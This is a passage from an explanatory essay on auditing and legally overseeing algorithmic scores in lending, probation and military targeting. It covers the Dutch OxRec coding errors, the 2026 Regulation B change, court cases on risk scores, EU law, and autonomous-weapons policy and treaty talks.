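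People disagree about how much accuracy a lender should give up. Sharma cites the argument that lenders needn't adopt an alternative that fails to meet their "business objective", however they define it. This lets the lender choose the standard for every alternative. If it defines its objective as predicting missed payments within two years, a model better at finding families who will keep their homes for ten years could count as a failure. An auditor should therefore question the business objective before accepting that no better model exists.

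Sharma would rather concentrate on a model's inputs, and proposes flagging any input with a range of values that reveals membership of a protected group. Let π be the group's share of applicants, and let B be how many times more common those values must be among members than among others. The lender flags the input if the group's share of the people with those values reaches:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

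With B set at 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 37 percent for a group that makes up 3 percent. Without this adjustment, lenders would hardly ever flag an input that reveals a small group. The lender can alter a flagged input to make it less revealing instead of removing it. Sharma tested the method on synthetic and public data and reports that the altered inputs still improved predictions. But altering the inputs doesn't change the target variable, and in the health-care case the target was the source of the bias.

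### Errors in the Dutch probation score

A good objective is no help if the software calculates something else. Probation officers in the Netherlands advise courts and prosecutors with the help of OxRec, a score that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate examined the program's code, design documents and version history. Its report, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), describes three programming errors that had been there since the service adopted OxRec in 2018:

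- Programmers had swapped the formulas for people in custody and people at liberty, so OxRec gave the first group scores that were too low and the second group scores that were too high.
- The program treated anyone held for less than six months as being at liberty. Because of the swap, these people happened to get the right formula.
- The weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk of people with drug problems look too low.

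Researchers built OxRec from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also used it on suspects and on people who had never been to prison. The service defined 11 of the 13 facts differently from the original researchers, and it scored everyone as though they had no serious mental illness. In a Dutch validation study the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

The inspectorate ran a computer simulation of the possible combinations of answers and estimated that the errors in the software and the method put about 21 percent of general reoffending scores in the wrong risk category, 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6 percent. These are shares of simulated cases, so the share of real people placed in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

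The government published the findings on 12 February 2026, and the probation service stopped using OxRec the same day. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the government's letter to parliament, said that the service had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn and planned to bring OxRec back after further repairs. It also said that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because officers had combined the score with their own judgement.

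OxRec's formula was public and researchers had validated it, but neither safeguard could show that the software used it wrongly. An ordinary accuracy audit of the scores officers received might have exposed the error, because people in custody would probably have reoffended more often than their scores predicted, and people at liberty less often. Agencies should therefore still audit accuracy, both in the working system and in the published formula.

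It was also hard for officers to notice the errors. They couldn't see how much each fact contributed to a score, and an internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

In its review, the inspectorate also warned that two of OxRec's inputs, a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. Fixing the code won't address this concern. Law professor Gijs van Dijck had raised a similar one in 2020, but the service decided there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it. It has now promised to investigate.

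### What auditors need to see

The health-care audit was possible because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its target variable and detailed medical records for the same patients. They got these by working with a hospital that used the algorithm, and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. A lender or parole board could open its own system to auditors in the same way, unless its contract with the vendor forbids it.

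The access auditors need depends on what they want to find out. To compare people with equal scores, they need only the scores, group membership and a second measure of the goal. To test alternative targets, they also need the training data, or something close to it. To find errors like those in OxRec, they need the code, and they can use the version history to see when each error began.

Outside auditors usually have less information. The Markup had no credit scores when it studied mortgage refusals, and researchers who study COMPAS can see its scores but not its proprietary formula. Outsiders don't even have the scores for most targeting systems. The law can require institutions to provide more, but auditors also have to protect the people in the records.

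Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't publish their patients' records, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. Mhasawade and colleagues later used that dataset in their own analysis. An artificial dataset lets other researchers check a method, but not the accuracy of the original records. Targeting data are probably too sensitive to release even in artificial form. An army could instead let independent inspectors with security clearance examine the scores and the evidence behind them, then publish the error rates without identifying any person or place.

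## Laws and institutions that oversee these decisions

The law can force institutions to give auditors the scores and records they need. It can also give people a right to an explanation, a way to stop a system, or compensation.

### Lending and the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in credit, requires US lenders that refuse an application to tell the applicant the main reasons. These usually come from the model's inputs, such as high debts or a short credit history. They explain what lowered the score, but not why the lender chose to predict missed payments or where it set the threshold.

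An applicant who wants to challenge the objective itself has to rely mainly on anti-discrimination law, which offers two theories. Disparate treatment covers lenders that deliberately treat people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact covers neutral rules with unequal effects and doesn't require intent. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests as proxies for the ability to do the jobs, without showing that either measured it.

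For nearly 50 years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), included a disparate impact standard called the "effects test". If a lender's practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice could be unlawful if the lender could reasonably meet that need equally well by less unequal means.

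That last condition allows a court to examine a badly chosen objective. Suppose a lender uses a model that predicts missed payments within two years, and approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. Another model, which predicts which families will lose their homes within ten years, would approve 60 percent of white applicants and 54 percent of Black applicants without increasing the lender's losses. Under the effects test, the lender would have to switch models or show that the second didn't meet its needs. The lender would win under an intent rule once the court accepted that nobody had chosen the two-year target because of race. That would usually be true, since designers mostly choose targets for convenience.

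A disparate impact claim can challenge an objective only if it harms protected groups unequally. If the two-year target led a lender to reject good borrowers at the same rate in every group, nobody could bring such a claim against it. A lender can also defend a poor target by defining its business need narrowly.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed the effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

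The new commentary still bans neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, but only if the lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or hurt people because of that trait. "Proxy" has its legal meaning here, a stand-in for something like race, not for the lender's goal. A lender that uses postcodes to avoid Black borrowers still breaks the law, but even very unequal results don't break it if they come from a poor target variable that the lender chose sincerely.

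The CFPB's rule relies mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the CFPB reads that phrase as not covering effects. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into the regulation in 1977, it relied on congressional committee reports, including one in which a committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB considers such reports too weak to outweigh the text.

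Critics reply that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, like ECOA, has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that section too. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no such exemption. Critics also point out that courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages under ECOA, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks this could refer to degrees of intent.

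Both readings are plausible, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under ECOA. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis of the statute's text, and two others have assumed the claims are allowed without deciding. One of the two decisions accepting them was later vacated on other grounds. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the new interpretation.

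The CFPB also gives policy reasons for the rule. It fears that lenders will avoid useful new products because they can't predict the effects on each group, and that the effects test further burdens developers of AI credit models. Shirley Jones of the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, notes that the CFPB expects lower compliance costs but lacks the data to quantify the savings. The rule's opponents argued that intent is hardest to prove when a complex model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that hidden discrimination would still be illegal, and that Congress had chosen to leave unintended effects out of the law.

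Its constitutional argument is that the effects test pushes lenders to balance approvals by race, which could violate the right to equal protection. This objection is stronger against setting a lower threshold for one group, which treats individuals differently by race, than against changing the target variable, which applies the same formula to everyone. The manufacturer in the health-care case changed the target variable. A critic of disparate impact could still object that the race of the people affected was a reason for such a change.

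Opponents wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging three changes, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The changes end disparate-impact liability, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

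### What mortgage applicants can still do

Mortgage applicants keep more protection than people who want a car loan or a credit card, because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act. A plaintiff must identify the policy that causes a gap in approval rates, not just show that the gap exists. That is difficult when the policy is a confidential model and the applicant has seen only a short list of reasons for the denial.

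The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed repealing its regulation on such claims. A repeal would remove federal guidance on how to prove them and would probably mean fewer federal cases. However, an agency can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of a statute.

Enforcement weakened before the new rule took effect. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Venable, reports that the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. This matters because a regulator can inspect a lender's model before anyone sues, while a private applicant usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first.

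States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test the model for such effects. An effects test can catch an input like this, which is based on other people's defaults, without evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. But borrowers' protection now depends more on which state they live in.

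### Secret scores in court

Defendants have had less success challenging risk scores. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the formula was a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

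The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also ruled that reports containing COMPAS scores must warn judges about the secret formula, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin at the time, and concerns that the tool overstates the risk posed by minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

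Checking the inputs would catch an incorrect number of arrests, but not a wrong weight or a swapped formula, such as the errors that went unnoticed for years in the Dutch OxRec score. The required warnings also omit that COMPAS is tested against arrests instead of crimes. Even complete warnings might not help much, since experiments give little reason to expect that people can work out how far to discount a flawed score.

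Other courts have allowed more access. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court ruled that a judge had violated a man's rights by refusing him the full risk assessment used to set his level of probation supervision. New York prisoners serving long sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles brought another suit, *Flores v. Stanford*. In 2021, a federal court in that case ordered the company behind COMPAS to give technical material to the prisoners' expert on condition that it stayed confidential. This seems a sensible compromise because it protects the company from competitors while letting an expert examine the model.

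A prisoner seeking parole has weaker rights than a defendant at sentencing. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to early release. Where state law creates an expectation of parole, a chance to be heard and a brief statement of reasons can satisfy due process. Louisiana denies prisoners even a hearing unless TIGER rates them as low risk. Damages are also hard to win, because US courts generally protect parole board members from claims over their decisions.

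### Rules on testing risk scores

Some legislatures have regulated the tools directly. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk assessment tools at least every three years and publish information about them. Idaho's 2019 law opens the data and records behind pretrial tools to public inspection and bars companies from using trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant. At the federal level, annual reviews under the First Step Act have exposed coding errors in PATTERN and racial differences in its accuracy.

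Idaho's open-records approach helps more than California's validation rule when a score predicts the wrong thing. An agency can satisfy a validation rule by testing its score against arrests, even if arrests are the wrong target. Open records at least let outsiders find out what the designers chose to predict and argue against that choice.

Canada's Supreme Court has gone further than most US courts by treating checking that risk assessment tools are accurate as a legal duty. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, objected that the prison service used psychological and risk assessment tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The court held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating.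 Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools were biased. But the court only declared that the service had broken the law, and did not ban the tools or award him damages.

### Europe

The European Union regulates automated decisions more directly. Its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. Lenders could once try to avoid this rule by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on a credit agency's score.

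In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for credit agencies to avoid explaining their scores by saying that lenders make the decisions. A German lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain it, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would claim that it hadn't decided anything.

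The court considered how much the software influenced the decision, not who formally signed it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit decision. Handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

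The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for companies that build and use high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so it can cover probation and prison services. Providers must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, and regulators can order them to correct or withdraw a system.

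Two of the Act's less noticed duties come close to requiring an audit of the objective. Providers must document what a system is designed to optimise, and they must examine their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that trained a score on arrests would have to document that target and its assumption about how arrests relate to crime. The Act doesn't require the company to choose a better target, but an inspector could question the documented target and assumption.

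None of these powers has yet been tested on a credit or reoffending score, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for both to December 2027. EU banks will then have to document what their credit scores optimise. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so armies won't have to do this for software that marks people as fighters.

### What the law of war requires

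International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, is the main protection for people in a war zone. Its central duties require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The principle of distinction limits attacks to military targets, and a person must be treated as a civilian when there is doubt. The law sets no percentage for how certain a commander must be, so it doesn't directly settle whether a score of 80 is enough. Proportionality compares the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and a score for how closely someone resembles known fighters measures neither. Precaution requires commanders to take whatever steps are feasible to verify a target and reduce harm, such as checking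 a recent satellite image or waiting until a family has left.

The laws of war are closer to the real goal than anything in US lending law. An army can't defend an unlawful strike by showing that its software predicted its target variable well. But investigators generally judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time. If a strike goes wrong because a model was trained on a bad label or a database entry was out of date, the officer who approved it may have acted reasonably, and the people who built or maintained the system had no direct part in the decision. A serious error can therefore kill civilians without any individual being guilty.

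Weapons reviews are meant to catch problems earlier. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons under its own policies. It is less clear whether software that recommends targets counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the US should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for a system such as Lavender, where the choice of label can affect thousands of strikes before any bomb is released.

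The quality of a legal review also depends on the time and evidence available to reviewers. The Pentagon has ordered legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to take about 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That may be enough time to review a drone jammer that resembles earlier ones, but testing a targeting objective would require independently investigating a sample of flagged people, which nobody could do in 10 days.

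### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

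The directive barely covers decision-support systems. Its strictest reviews are for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, whereas a person approves the targets that Maven recommends. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. An official could comply fully with the directive without asking what a target-recommendation model was trained to predict.

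The policy may become looser. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect people if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, emphasises that the order also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text is publicly known, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can assess.

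Outsiders also know little about how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss reviews of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that it still disclosed little. Outsiders don't have even a count of the systems that reviewers rejected or sent back, so they can't tell whether the process stops any weapons.

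Suppliers can impose limits through their contracts, but they have little protection if the government objects. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's policy is that vendors must accept any lawful use of their models.

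### Investigating and compensating for civilian harm

Military lawyers and commanders can't take precautions without staff to check targets. Under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon put specialists in its commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from past strikes. By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut these staff sharply. The law of war doesn't set how many people must check a list of targets, so a government can weaken oversight by cutting staff without changing any rule.

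The same specialists compare what planners expected a strike to do with what it did, so they could have supplied the best available evidence for auditing targeting software. Cutting their positions makes errors more likely and harder to count.

Survivors have almost no way to force an investigation or get compensation. The United States can make condolence payments to the families of civilians it kills, but they are voluntary. Congress authorised up to $3 million for these payments in 2020, and the Pentagon reported that it had paid nothing that year. Foreign victims of US strikes also have little chance in US courts, which generally leave military decisions to the president and protect secret intelligence from disclosure.

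### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended in a compromise on 21 November 2026. An expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

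Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* reports. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

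Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants might not cover the systems in the best-documented cases. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while Lavender and Maven produce recommendations for people to approve. A 20-second approval would count as a human decision unless the treaty's rules were based on the software's real influence, which the European court considered in the SCHUFA case.

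### Whether oversight is weakest where errors are hardest to reverse

The table compares what people in the three fields can do under US law.

| | Mortgages | Parole and sentencing | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | Lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal | Defendants can challenge the inputs; access to the formula varies by court and state | No practical right |
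| Inspect the system | Regulators can; private parties may after they sue | Courts and legislatures sometimes order it | The military, its inspectors and Congress, mostly in secret |
| Stop its use | Courts and regulators | Courts and legislatures | Commanders and the government |
| Compensate people | Damages through the courts | Rarely | Voluntary payments |

The order of the columns supports the claim that oversight is weakest where errors are hardest to reverse. A family wrongly refused by one lender can apply to another, although it may lose the house it wanted. A prisoner wrongly refused parole can sometimes win release but can't get back the lost years, and a wrongful strike can't be reversed.

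Legal protections on paper are in some ways strongest for military targeting. The law of war requires commanders to consider the harm to civilians, and people who break it can go to prison. US lending law doesn't require a lender to weigh the harm of refusing a family that would have repaid. The protections for targeting fail mainly because outsiders can't see the evidence or compel anyone to act on it.

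Congress requires annual published tests of PATTERN, but no law requires them for Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, even though a wrongly refused mortgage is easier to correct than extra time in prison. The CFPB's rule has weakened oversight of lending, which has narrowed the gap between the fields without better protecting prisoners or civilians in war.

Political power and secrecy probably explain the differences in oversight among the three fields better than reversibility does. Borrowers are customers and voters, and they can hire lawyers. Many prisoners can't vote, and civilians under attack are usually foreigners with no political influence in the attacking country. Secrecy also increases from lending, where companies protect trade secrets, to targeting, which relies on military intelligence. Three fields are too few to separate these causes, but power and secrecy better explain the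 oversight of PATTERN, the federal prison risk assessment tool, because Congress ordered the testing and the Justice Department had no competitors to hide its formula from.
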